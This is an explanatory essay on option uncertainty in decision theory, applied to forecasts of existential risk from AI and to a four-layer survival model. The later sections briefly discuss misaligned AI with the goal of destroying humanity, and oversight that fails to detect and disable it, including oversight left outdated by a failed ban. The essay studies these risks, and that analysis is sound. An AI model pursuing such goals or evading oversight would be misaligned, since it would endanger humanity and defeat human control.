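# Option uncertainty in decision models of existential risk from AI

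## What option uncertainty is

Option uncertainty is uncertainty about what an action would bring about, as distinct from uncertainty about what the world is like. For example, a government considering a ban on research into extremely powerful AI may not know how close anyone is to building these systems, or whether a rival state runs a secret project. Inspectors or spies could in principle answer those questions before the government acts. But the government may also not know whether laboratories would respond to the ban by complying, moving abroad, or carrying on in secret with less attention to safety. Officials who agree on every detail of the present situation can still disagree about which of these would follow.

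*Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) defined option uncertainty, and *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applied it to the risk that AI destroys humanity. Bradley and Drechsler began with a BBC radio discussion of how to prevent a war over Iran's nuclear programme. The panellists were unsure how likely it was that Iran was building a bomb, what Israel might do about it (attack, apply sanctions or do nothing), and what each response would lead to in either case. Proof that Iran was building a bomb would have settled only the first question, and the results of an attack would have remained as hard to foresee as before.

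### Savage's decision table

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table, a form that goes back to Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Each row is an option (or act), something the decision-maker can choose to do, including doing nothing. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that the decision-maker does not control. Each cell holds the consequence of taking that option in that state.

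Savage's example is a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten and will be wasted if it isn't used in this omelette.

| Option | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
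| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

To choose, the cook needs two more things: a probability for each state, and a utility for each consequence, which is a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an option A is then the average of the utilities in its row, with the probabilities of the states as weights:

EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(C₁) + P(S₂) × U(C₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Cₙ)

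Here C₁ is the consequence of A in state S₁, and so on along the row. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if following this rule with some probabilities and utilities.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 6 points, a five-egg omelette 5 and no omelette 0, with half a point off for having to wash a saucer or losing a good egg. With these values, the best choice depends only on the probability that the egg is rotten. The cook should use the bowl if it is below 10%, use the saucer if it is between 10% and two-thirds, and throw the egg away if it is higher.

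It does so only because the cook already knows what would happen in every cell. Savage raised the case of a cook who isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. His answer was to split the states further until the doubt became a doubt about the world. Suppose instead that we keep the two columns, with the chance of a rotten egg at exactly 20%, and that a rotten egg in the bowl either ruins the omelette or leaves a poor one worth 4. The bowl is then better than the saucer only if the chance that a rotten egg ruins the omelette is below 37.5%. The cook doesn't know that chance, and so can't choose despite knowing the exact odds that the egg is rotten. Bradley and Drechsler represent such a case by putting a set of possible consequences in each cell where Savage has one, and the larger the sets, the greater the option uncertainty.

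Savage recognized that consequences are rarely definite. He described a man named Jones who is choosing between a sedan and a convertible at a thousand dollars each, or no car at all. The results of these choices are uncertain, though it is natural to treat them as sure. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones manages a long vacation somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if sickness in the family causes a financial emergency. Savage concluded that in everyday decision problems, acts with uncertain results have to stand in for sure consequences. He called a problem simplified in this way a "small world", and admitted that he could not give general criteria for choosing a good one.

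In some policy choices, the simplification hides what matters most. In *Making Climate Decisions*, Bradley and Steele (2015) sketched a table for a planner who must decide how far to cut emissions. The columns are possible rises in average global temperature, and the cells show future food production. But food production also depends on regional weather and on how well institutions cope, so each cell contains a range of possible harvests. The columns are also a problem, because the probability of each temperature rise depends on which option the planner takes. Measures against AI risk plausibly have both features. A ban could change both how soon powerful systems arrive and how well prepared people are when they do.

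### Nature, object and severity

Bradley and Drechsler classify uncertainty along three dimensions. One is its nature, which depends on the kind of judgement involved. Empirical uncertainty is about what is, was or would be the case, normative uncertainty is about what is desirable, and modal uncertainty is about what is possible. Another is its object, which is either a fact (how things are) or a counterfact (how things would be if something were different). In their example, someone wonders whether a burglar alarm would sound during a break-in. The uncertainty is about a fact if a burglar is going to come, and about a counterfact if none ever does.

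Nature and object together give six positions. The two entries in brackets are ones that Bradley and Drechsler offer only tentatively.

| Object | Empirical | Normative | Modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | State uncertainty | Ethical uncertainty | State-space uncertainty |
| Counterfacts | Option uncertainty | [How to value acts] | [Which acts are possible] |

The decision about a ban can involve all four of the firm entries. Officials face state uncertainty if they do not know whether a rival has a secret project. They face ethical uncertainty if they do not know how to weigh the medicines that a ban would delay against a lower risk of disaster. They face state-space uncertainty if they suspect that the state that will matter is missing from their list because nobody has thought of it. They face option uncertainty if they do not know what the ban would lead to, even in a given state.

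Option uncertainty counts as empirical because it calls for a description of what an option would cause. Two officials with identical values, who also agree on what could happen, may still disagree about what the ban would cause. It counts as counterfactual because it concerns what would happen if someone took the option. Bradley and Drechsler give the example of a traveller at an unfamiliar fork in the road who goes right, believing that the left fork would lead to a dead end. The traveller's choice depends on a belief about a journey that never takes place.

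The same holds for most of the beliefs behind any choice, since a decision-maker takes one option and gives up the rest. This also limits what anyone can learn afterwards. A government that imposes a ban will see what happens under it but not what would have happened without it, so the ban's critics and defenders can go on disputing that indefinitely.

The remaining dimension, severity, is how far the available information falls short of supporting a precise judgement. It ranges from certainty to ignorance, where there is no relevant information. Between these are mild uncertainty, where there is enough information for a precise judgement, and severe uncertainty, where there is enough only for a partial or imprecise one. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair can confidently assign a probability of one-half to heads on the next toss, but someone who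 knows nothing about the coin's bias may reasonably decline to name any figure.

The severity of uncertainty is independent of its nature and object, so option uncertainty can be mild or severe. A company that has run a safety filter on a large, representative sample of requests may have good statistics on what the filter will do. No government has comparable statistics on bans of extremely powerful AI. The usual reading of Savage's table allows only one kind of uncertainty, which is mild and about the state. Bradley and Drechsler hold that an analyst can often convert the other kinds into state uncertainty, but only by making the uncertainty more severe.

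### Risk, uncertainty and option value

The economists Frank Knight, in 1921, and John Maynard Keynes, in 1937, drew the best-known distinction in this area, between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. Keynes considered the prospect of a European war uncertain because nobody had a scientific basis for calculating its probability. He considered the weather only moderately uncertain and did not count roulette as uncertain.

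Knight and Keynes asked how much anyone knows about the odds, which Bradley and Drechsler treat as a question of severity. The odds may concern a state or the effect of an option. A cook who has no idea how old the sixth egg is does not know the odds that it is rotten, but does know what each of the three options would do with a rotten egg. The toss of a fair coin is the reverse case, if the conditions at the moment of the toss do not determine how it lands. The odds are known, but no description of the state is enough to determine the consequence. Grossi introduces option uncertainty as a type of unquantifiable risk, in line with Knight and Keynes. On Bradley and Drechsler's definition it can be quantifiable, although in the case of AI it often will not be.

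Bradley and Steele extend the term to include doubt about which options are available. For example, a government may not know whether it can require everyone to drive solar-powered cars. One could reply that its real option is to fund research into affordable ones. How an analyst words the option also matters for AI policy, because a government can choose to attempt a ban, but it is much less clear whether it can choose a ban that works.

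Option uncertainty is different from option value, which is the value of keeping choices open. A company that postpones releasing a model can still release it next year, but it cannot take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them. Postponing has option value if the company expects to learn something useful in the meantime. This may be a fact about the present, such as whether the model can already describe how to make a weapon, so postponing can have option value even if the company is certain what each option would do in each state.

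### Why one P(doom) figure cannot rank safety measures

Public debate about AI risk often centers on P(doom), the probability that humanity does not survive advanced AI, with each forecaster defining survival in their own way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10% (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how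 to make a sensible estimate, a remark Harford (2026) quotes with approval in *The problem with P(doom)*.

Some of the spread in estimates of extinction risk comes from differing definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a single extinction probability can be informative only when its time horizon, endpoint and assumptions about deployment are clear. Even a forecast that met these conditions would not show which safety measure to choose.

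The reason is that a forecaster has to predict what people will do. Suppose that governments will either attempt a ban or not. P(doom) is then an average of two risks:

P(doom) = P(ban) × P(doom given a ban) + P(no ban) × P(doom given no ban)

Two forecasters can both give a ban a 50% chance and both report a P(doom) of 10%, yet give opposite advice about whether to impose one. One puts the risk at 5% with a ban and 15% without. The other thinks a ban would drive research underground, and puts the risk at 15% with a ban and 5% without. Ranking the options requires the risk under each one, which can't be recovered from the average.

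Even the two separate risks can be misread. Governments might attempt a ban only after a frightening accident. News of a ban would then be evidence that AI had turned out to be dangerous, and a forecaster should raise the estimate of risk, even if the ban itself made everyone safer. A decision about the ban should instead use the risk if governments were to impose it and everything it does not influence stayed the same. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether ordinary conditional probabilities can express this risk. Bradley and Drechsler think they cannot, and conclude that option uncertainty needs its own probability measure.

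Some writers on AI risk have made a similar complaint without using the vocabulary of decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the use of such numbers partly because "you want action-conditional doom", in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Several readers objected that this question leaves open whose policy is meant and treats prevention as all or nothing. One of them found it more useful to estimate the chance of a bad outcome given a particular strategy for reducing the risk and some facts about how misaligned the systems are. This amounts to Savage's table, with the strategies as rows, the facts about misalignment as columns, and a probability of disaster in each cell.

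A forecast has some bearing on action. One participant in the discussion of *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* divided the number into the chance of survival if nobody acts on the risk and the amount by which sustained effort could reduce the risk. The risk under inaction is the most that any measure can remove. If it is one in a thousand, even the best policy removes only one chance in a thousand, and a burdensome ban would be hard to justify on that ground. If it is one in five, a great deal may be worth trying. But this limit is the same for every measure, and it doesn't show which ones would increase the risk.

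## Taking an umbrella: can option uncertainty be reduced to uncertainty about the world?

Bradley and Drechsler's main example of option uncertainty is a walker's decision about whether to carry an umbrella. A table in Savage's style makes the choice look simple.

| Option | It rains | It stays fine |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry, with an umbrella to carry | Dry, with an umbrella to carry |
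| Leave it at home | Soaked | Dry |

The entry for taking the umbrella in the rain may be wrong, because the umbrella may have holes, the wind may turn it inside out, or the rain may blow in from the side. Even a walker who was certain it would rain would not know whether the umbrella would keep them dry.

Bradley and Drechsler point out that one could also describe this as doubt about which options are available. If "taking the umbrella" is defined as doing something that keeps the walker dry in the rain, the walker does not know whether they can do it, since the umbrella in the hall may leak. Bradley (2015), in a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (published in 2017), saw little substantive difference between the two descriptions and used "option uncertainty" for both.

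Most decisions involve some option uncertainty, and often it is harmless. Decision theorists have dealt with the harmful cases in several ways. Some approaches turn option uncertainty into uncertainty about the state of the world, which Savage's method can handle. Another turns it into uncertainty about how good the consequences are, and others leave it in the decision table and try to measure it.

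### Adding detail to the states

The usual response is the one that Savage gave for the omelette, which is to split the states further. With the wind and the condition of the umbrella added, the rainy part of the table might look like this:

| Option | Light wind, sound umbrella | Light wind, holes | Strong wind, sound umbrella | Strong wind, holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry | Damp | Soaked | Soaked |
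| Leave it at home | Soaked | Soaked | Soaked | Soaked |

The walker is now unsure only about which column is actual. Checking the fabric and a weather forecast would remove much of this uncertainty.

One objection is that chance may be irreducible. According to the best scientific theories, the world is not purely deterministic. If it is partly a matter of chance whether a gust turns the umbrella inside out, no prior description of the sky and the umbrella, however detailed, will settle it. Bradley's draft contains an answer, which is to let a cell hold a lottery, such as a 90% chance of staying dry and a 10% chance of a soaking. Lotteries with known chances can be valued using the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. This helps only if the walker knows the chances.

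The other objection is that nobody can list every contingency. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, gave the example of predicting exactly where a thrown ball will land, which requires taking account of the ball's mass, the angle of the throw, the air pressure, the speed and direction of the wind, and so on. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of columns, so twenty questions produce more than a million. Savage himself conceded that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" by considering everything relevant.

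Even with a complete list, the walker would have to know what the umbrella does in each column, for example whether a small hole matters in a light wind. Without that knowledge, the same uncertainty remains in every cell of the larger table. Drechsler adds that splitting the states can change the probabilities people assign, and therefore which option comes out best, so the larger table may not represent quite the same decision.

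### Dependency hypotheses

An analyst can define each state by its effects instead of listing the causes. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis used states called dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies what consequence every available option would produce. Robert Stalnaker proposed writing such a state as a string of conditional sentences: "if the walker took the umbrella, they would stay dry; if they left it at home, they would get soaked."

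With two options and three possible consequences (dry, damp and soaked), there are nine hypotheses:

| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | H6 | H7 | H8 | H9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry | Dry | Dry | Damp | Damp | Damp | Soaked | Soaked | Soaked |
| Leave it at home | Dry | Damp | Soaked | Dry | Damp | Soaked | Dry | Damp | Soaked |

Rain, wind and holes no longer appear in the columns. H1 is true if the weather stays fine, H3 if it pours and the umbrella works, and H9 if a storm soaks everyone. The walker doesn't need to know which combinations of wind and fabric would make H3 true. H7 covers the case in which taking the umbrella backfires. The walker might set out on foot because they have it and get caught in a storm, when they would otherwise have caught the bus.

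The walker can then work out expected utilities by Savage's rule, with the nine hypotheses as the states.

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argued that an analyst can put any decision by a single person into this form. But the table grows quickly. Any consequence may follow from each option, so the number of hypotheses is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of options. Two options and three consequences give 3² = 9 hypotheses, and five options and four consequences give 4⁵ = 1,024.

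Chance also causes a problem here. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The bettor is certain to lose either $99 or $100. But if nothing settles how the coin would land, neither "the bettor would lose $99" nor "the bettor would lose $100" is true. Both statements get a probability of zero, so betting has an expected value of zero, the same as not betting.

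Lewis avoided this result by letting the hypotheses specify chances. One hypothesis might be that the walker would have a 90% chance of staying dry with the umbrella and a 20% chance without it. This answers the objection from irreducible chance, but the list of hypotheses is no longer finite, since a chance can take any value from zero to one. Another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, preferred to define a hypothesis as a full description of the factors that causally affect the outcome and are outside the chooser's influence. His definition is closer to the table of winds and holes, though he did not require anyone to write the factors down. Gallow shows that, under certain assumptions about chance and evidence, each option has the same expected utility on both definitions.

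### Coarser consequences

It is also possible to leave the states alone and describe the consequences less exactly, until the walker can be certain of them.

| Option | It rains | It stays fine |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Out in the rain with an umbrella | Out in fine weather with an umbrella |
| Leave it at home | Out in the rain without an umbrella | Out in fine weather without an umbrella |

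Every entry is now correct. But the walker has to decide how good it is to be out in the rain with an umbrella, and that depends on whether the umbrella keeps the rain off. Suppose being dry is worth 10 points, being damp 6 and being soaked 0, with one point off for carrying the umbrella. The entry could then be worth 9, 5 or −1. Choosing a single figure, such as 7, means judging how likely the umbrella is to fail, which the walker was unable to do.

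Savage accepted this simplification for everyday "small worlds", and his theorem permits it. Dietrich notes that Savage's axioms imply infinitely many states but allow the consequences to be crude.

Bradley and Drechsler classify the resulting doubt as a version of ethical uncertainty, but the label fits loosely. They distinguish someone who does not know how fast or safe a Porsche is from someone who knows every specification but cannot decide whether speed matters more than safety. The walker is more like the first person, since they may know exactly how much they mind getting wet and lack only facts, such as how cold the rain will be. Coarsening the consequences includes the uncertainty about these facts in a utility, so a reader cannot see it in the finished table.

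### Sets of possible consequences

The doubt stays visible if each cell lists every outcome the walker thinks is possible. In this table, the walker knows how each kind of weather would affect someone without an umbrella but is less sure how well the umbrella would work.

| Option | Drizzle | Steady rain | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | {dry} | {dry, damp} | {damp, soaked} |
| Leave it at home | {damp} | {soaked} | {soaked} |

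*Coping With Ignorance* (Ghirardato 1995; journal version 2001), by the economist Paolo Ghirardato, develops a theory of choice for tables of this kind. It considers people who know that their picture of a decision is too coarse, for instance because something unforeseen may happen. Suppose the chances of drizzle, steady rain and a storm are 50%, 30% and 20%. With the umbrella, the walker is certain to stay dry in drizzle and certain to get wet in a storm, but may or may not stay dry in steady rain. The theory therefore assigns 50% to staying dry and 20% to getting wet. The 30% for steady rain counts towards neither, so the two figures add up to 70%, whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 100%.

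Ghirardato calls such a measure a belief function. If the walker learns that the umbrella works well in steady rain, the missing 30% goes to staying dry. Ghirardato argued that if people's picture of the decision is faithful to reality and becomes increasingly fine, they come to resemble Savage's decision-maker in the limit. The set in each cell would then shrink to a single consequence.

A set of possible outcomes leaves out how likely each one is. The entry {damp, soaked} is the same whether the umbrella fails in every second storm or in one storm out of a million. This does not matter in steady rain, where even the worst outcome with the umbrella is better than a soaking. In a storm, the walker might carry the umbrella and still get soaked, so they need either a rule for choosing among sets or some probabilities. Drechsler's thesis took the first approach and showed that people who dislike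 option uncertainty and see none in the status quo will tend to stay with it.

### Evidential and causal probability

The second course is to assign probabilities directly to the consequences of each option. Bradley's draft recommends this for measuring option uncertainty without reducing it to uncertainty about the world. The walker judges how likely they are to stay dry if they take the umbrella. Thinking of ways the umbrella might fail helps, but the walker does not have to think of all of them.

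Decision theorists disagree about how to read the word "if" in that judgement. Evidential decision theorists, such as Richard Jeffrey, use the probability of the consequence given that the person performs the act. Causal decision theorists, such as James Joyce, use its probability on the supposition that the person performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that the causal theory takes the dependence of the probabilities on the option "to be causal rather than merely evidential."

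The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose half of days are stormy and half are fine. The walker tends to follow the forecast, and so takes the umbrella on 90% of stormy days and 10% of fine ones. On stormy days, the walker always gets soaked without the umbrella and gets soaked 40% of the time with it. The walker never gets soaked on fine days.

| Option | Probability of a soaking given the act | Probability of a soaking on the supposition of the act |
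|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 36% | 20% |
| Leave it at home | 10% | 50% |

The first column reflects the walker's habits. Nine out of ten days with the umbrella are stormy, and the walker gets soaked on 40% of those, or 36% of all days with the umbrella. Only one in ten days without it is stormy, so the umbrella appears to make a soaking more likely. In the second column, the chance of a storm is 50% with or without the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather.

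An evidential decision theorist can reply that a walker who has heard the forecast should also take it into account. Once they do, deciding to take the umbrella may give them no further evidence about the weather, and the two columns will then match. This reply is much harder to make in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if they predicted that the chooser would take only that box and leave behind the thousand dollars beside it. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is there, but it cannot affect what the predictor has already done.

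Lewis held that Newcomb's problem and similar cases show that a theory of choice needs causal distinctions. Bradley and Drechsler agree that correlation is a poor guide in such cases, so they give option uncertainty its own probability measure. If evidential decision theory were correct, one probability measure would be enough for both option uncertainty and uncertainty about the world.

Dependency hypotheses weaken the case for a separate measure, because a single probability function over them yields the causal probabilities. In the example, one can assign 50% to the hypothesis that the walker avoids a soaking either way, 30% to the hypothesis that only the umbrella prevents one, and 20% to the hypothesis that the walker gets soaked either way. The probability of a soaking is then 20% with the umbrella and 50% without it, as in the second column. Gallow proves more generally that Lewis's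 and Joyce's methods agree as long as there is a fact about what the chances would be under each option and the chooser's beliefs follow those chances. Joyce doubted that there is always such a fact, and where there is none, he set only upper and lower limits on the probability.

### Does reduction always make the uncertainty more severe?

Bradley and Drechsler compare reducing one kind of uncertainty to another with sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another part, where it forms a bigger mound. They summarize their argument as showing that reduction to uncertainty about the world always increases severity, but in discussing the umbrella they write only that the move to dependency hypotheses is "likely" to do so. They call the general idea a hypothesis and hold that total uncertainty is conserved only "in a very rough sense". They do not prove it, and they give no common scale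 for comparing a set of consequences with a set of probabilities, so nobody could check whether the total stays the same. Drechsler's thesis explains that an increase in severity means that probabilities are harder to assign, not that there is more uncertainty overall.

This point has some merit. A walker may be willing to say that the umbrella fails in 40% of storms, but have no idea how to estimate the probability of H5, under which they would get equally damp with or without the umbrella.

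An orthodox Bayesian would reply that the hypotheses are propositions like any others, so one probability function over them is enough. Drechsler describes two versions of this view. Bruno de Finetti held that people know all their own probabilities equally well, so it is meaningless to call some of them ambiguous. In the other version, the walker assigns probabilities to the candidate probability functions and averages over them, which again produces a single function.

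The umbrella figures partly support the Bayesian. Suppose the walker knows from long records only that the chance of a soaking is 20% with the umbrella and 50% without it. These figures don't fix the probability that the walker would stay dry with the umbrella but get soaked without it. That probability can range from 30%, if the umbrella never causes a soaking, to 50%, if every soaking with the umbrella happens on a day when the walker would have stayed dry without it. The walker has therefore replaced two precise probabilities with a set of imprecise ones, as Bradley and Drechsler's hypothesis implies.

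This increase in severity does not affect the choice, however. If staying dry is worth 10 points and carrying the umbrella takes one point off, taking it has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it 5, wherever the probability lies between 30% and 50%. Each option's expected utility depends only on the chances of its own consequences, which are known from the records. The extra imprecision would matter only to a walker who cares how the options compare on the same day, for example one who would feel worse about getting soaked if the other choice would have prevented it.

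A walker who has borrowed a stranger's umbrella is worse off, since they have no records and cannot say how likely it is to fail. This uncertainty is severe whether or not it is expressed through dependency hypotheses, so the reduction does not cause it. The Bayesian still has to explain why the walker should assign a single probability to failure. Bradley and Drechsler argue against this requirement with a coin of unknown bias. Someone can win a prize by betting on heads, by betting on tails, or by accepting a 50% chance of the prize however the coin lands. On Savage's theory, anyone who is indifferent between heads and tails must also be indifferent between either bet and the third offer. Bradley and Drechsler do not think it irrational to prefer the third offer, whose odds are known.

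A vaccine raises the same problem with more at stake. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagined a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but might itself cause some, and nobody knows the probability of death with or without it. This is severe option uncertainty, though they don't use the term. They think it would be irrational for the official to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. They admit that the alternatives, such as keeping to standard practice or preparing for the worst case, also have faults, and conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice.

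They also argue that Savage's axioms are less convincing when an analyst has constructed the states than when the states come naturally with the problem. His proof derives a probability function from preferences among all conceivable acts, meaning every way of assigning consequences to states. The nine umbrella hypotheses and three consequences allow 3⁹ = 19,683 such acts. One of them keeps the walker dry under H9, the hypothesis that the walker gets soaked whatever they do. Schipper calls such acts incoherent. Only 64 of the acts give the walker, under every hypothesis, a result that one of the two real options would produce. Few people have preferences among the rest. A Bayesian can still adopt a single probability function over the hypotheses, but Savage's proof is then a weak reason for doing so, and the function needs support from evidence.

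Bradley's later work moves towards the Bayesians on how to represent option uncertainty. The 2015 draft's section on it goes through much the same treatments, but doesn't repeat the claim that reduction increases the severity of uncertainty, and leaves open how to measure option uncertainty. The finished book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), goes further, as Seamus Bradley, another philosopher, explained in a review. In the book, each possible world specifies both what is true and what would be true under each supposition. Two worlds can agree about everything that happens but differ about what would have happened if the walker had taken the umbrella. A single probability function over these worlds therefore covers uncertainty about what is true and about what would be true under each supposition.

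The book does not require everyone to have such a function. Its last part uses a set of probability functions to represent the beliefs of people who lack settled opinions. The walker with the borrowed umbrella may need a set, even if their table is the same as that of the walker with years of records, who can use a single function.

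## A ban on powerful AI that is tried and fails

Governments considering a ban on powerful AI are in much the same position as the walker with the borrowed umbrella, since nobody has records of how such bans turn out. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Perrigo (2026) reported that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban (*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

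An attempt to ban powerful AI could fail in several ways. Legislators might vote the ban down, companies might evade it, or it might hold for ten years and then collapse. Any of these failures could leave the world safer or more dangerous than if nobody had tried. Grossi raised the possibility of greater danger in a commentary on a model that three philosophers built to estimate P(doom).

### The four-layer model

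*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026, first published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2025) starts from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable of threatening humanity's survival. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The paper describes two main ways each premise could be false, and these four ways are the layers of the model.

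| Layer | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI attracts a great deal of talent and money |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI | Everyone has to agree, though each party gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity | AI and people may compete for resources and control |
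| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity | Even small risks of failure add up over thousands of years |

The model covers the next few thousand years. Humanity counts as destroyed if people die out, if their numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if they lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their future. Humanity would still count as surviving if AI systems held political power but left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

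Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to four coins, each of which may be biased. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one, and only four tails in a row lead to destruction. Writing T for the technical plateau, B for the ban, A for alignment and O for oversight, the probability of destruction is:

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(B fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and B fail) × P(O fails | T, B and A fail)

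The vertical bar means "given that", so each term is the chance that a layer fails once all the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working at that point, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Other estimates give very different results. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets a risk of about 66%, and an optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who thinks a ban is more likely to work than the other layers, with chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the order of the table, gets about 48%. For someone who thinks each layer's chance is between 5% and 25%, the paper gives a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

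Despite this spread, Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at 5% or more. They point out that anyone who sees at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI must think alignment and oversight together have at least a 75% chance of working to put the risk below 5%.

The cultural plateau is a ban that works for thousands of years. Governments might allow existing systems and forbid more powerful ones, ban machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. They might enforce the ban with a treaty like those on chemical weapons, with controls on the specialized chips that large models need, or through a taboo like the one against human cloning. The mildest form, which allows existing systems, needs a line between permitted and forbidden systems, and according to the paper this line will be fuzzy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the US bill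 by Sanders and Casar, has this problem. It defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and companies could argue for years about which models fit that description.

A government can choose only to attempt a ban, so the ban layer is a possible consequence of an option. The formula has no separate term for the attempt, which makes it easy to misuse. Suppose an adviser thinks a diplomatic campaign would raise the chance of a ban from 50% to 60%. If the other terms stay at 50%, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 5%. On this reasoning, any campaign that makes a ban more likely reduces the risk, and a campaign that fails does no harm.

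### Dependence between layers, and missing ones

Before turning to failed bans, Grossi questions the figure of 6.25%. The formula requires the chance that each layer works given that the earlier ones have failed. A 50% chance may seem reasonable for a layer one knows nothing about, but the failure of earlier layers may be evidence that later ones will fail too. Cappelen and colleagues themselves note that strategic conflict between AI and people would make both alignment and oversight harder. Someone who initially gives oversight a 50% chance should therefore lower that estimate on learning that alignment has failed.

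Taking such relationships into account, Grossi raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.375% on one calculation and to about 10.4% on another. Increasing one layer's chance of failure from 50% to 75%, with the other three unchanged, would also give 9.375%, and increasing it to five-sixths would give about 10.4%. Grossi describes the rise to 9.375% as 33%, but it is 50%, since the additional 3.125 percentage points are half of the original figure (and a third of the new one).

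The formula already allows for dependence between layers, because its terms are conditional probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues say that their 50% is the chance that a layer works after the previous ones have failed, so their arithmetic is correct. However, Grossi shows that ignorance about the layers is a poor reason for choosing 50% at every step.

There may also be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, which is a case of state-space uncertainty. Allowing for them lowers the estimated risk. Grossi gives a risk of 3.125% with one additional layer that has a 50% chance of working, and 0.39% with four such layers. These figures are so far apart that the number of unknown layers matters more than the correction for dependence.

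The philosopher Leonard Dung made a similar point in another commentary, arguing that the model provides only an upper bound on the risk. He thought it neglected one way of surviving, a world with many superhuman AI systems in which aligned ones restrain the rest. In their published replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and are happy to add such a world as a fifth layer, but they doubt that the model overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. There could always be another reason, but it would be odd if the list missed the one that mattered. The comparison works only if they understand how humanity might survive AI about as well as people understand why guests miss parties, which is doubtful. Their replies cover four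 commentaries, not including Grossi's.

Unknown layers of protection have less effect on a choice than on a forecast. If some unforeseen circumstance would save humanity half the time, whether or not governments attempt a ban, it halves the risk under both options and does not change which option is better. The effects of a failed attempt change the risk only if governments attempt a ban, so they can affect the choice.

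### How a failed ban could increase the risk

According to Grossi, a failed attempt to ban powerful AI might leave oversight methods outdated or give an AI a reason to be hostile.

Oversight could fall behind if a ban stopped open research while secret research continued. People developing ways to detect and disable dangerous systems would have no access to the newest ones, so when these came into use, the available methods would be suited to older, weaker AI. Cappelen and colleagues give this worry some support. They argue that old safety techniques may not work on more powerful systems, and that even without a ban there will be periods when new capabilities outpace the means of controlling them.

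Grossi supports the argument with an analogy to nuclear power, but offers no evidence for the analogy. It would require a case in which restrictions left the remaining reactors less safe than they would otherwise have been. That could happen, since a country that stops building reactors may run its old ones for longer and lose engineers who know how to improve them. But opposition to a technology can also lead to more work on safety. For decades after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US utilities ordered no new reactors that they later built, yet the industry quickly set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and raise standards. To support Grossi's claim, one would have to separate the effects of the restrictions from those of the accident.

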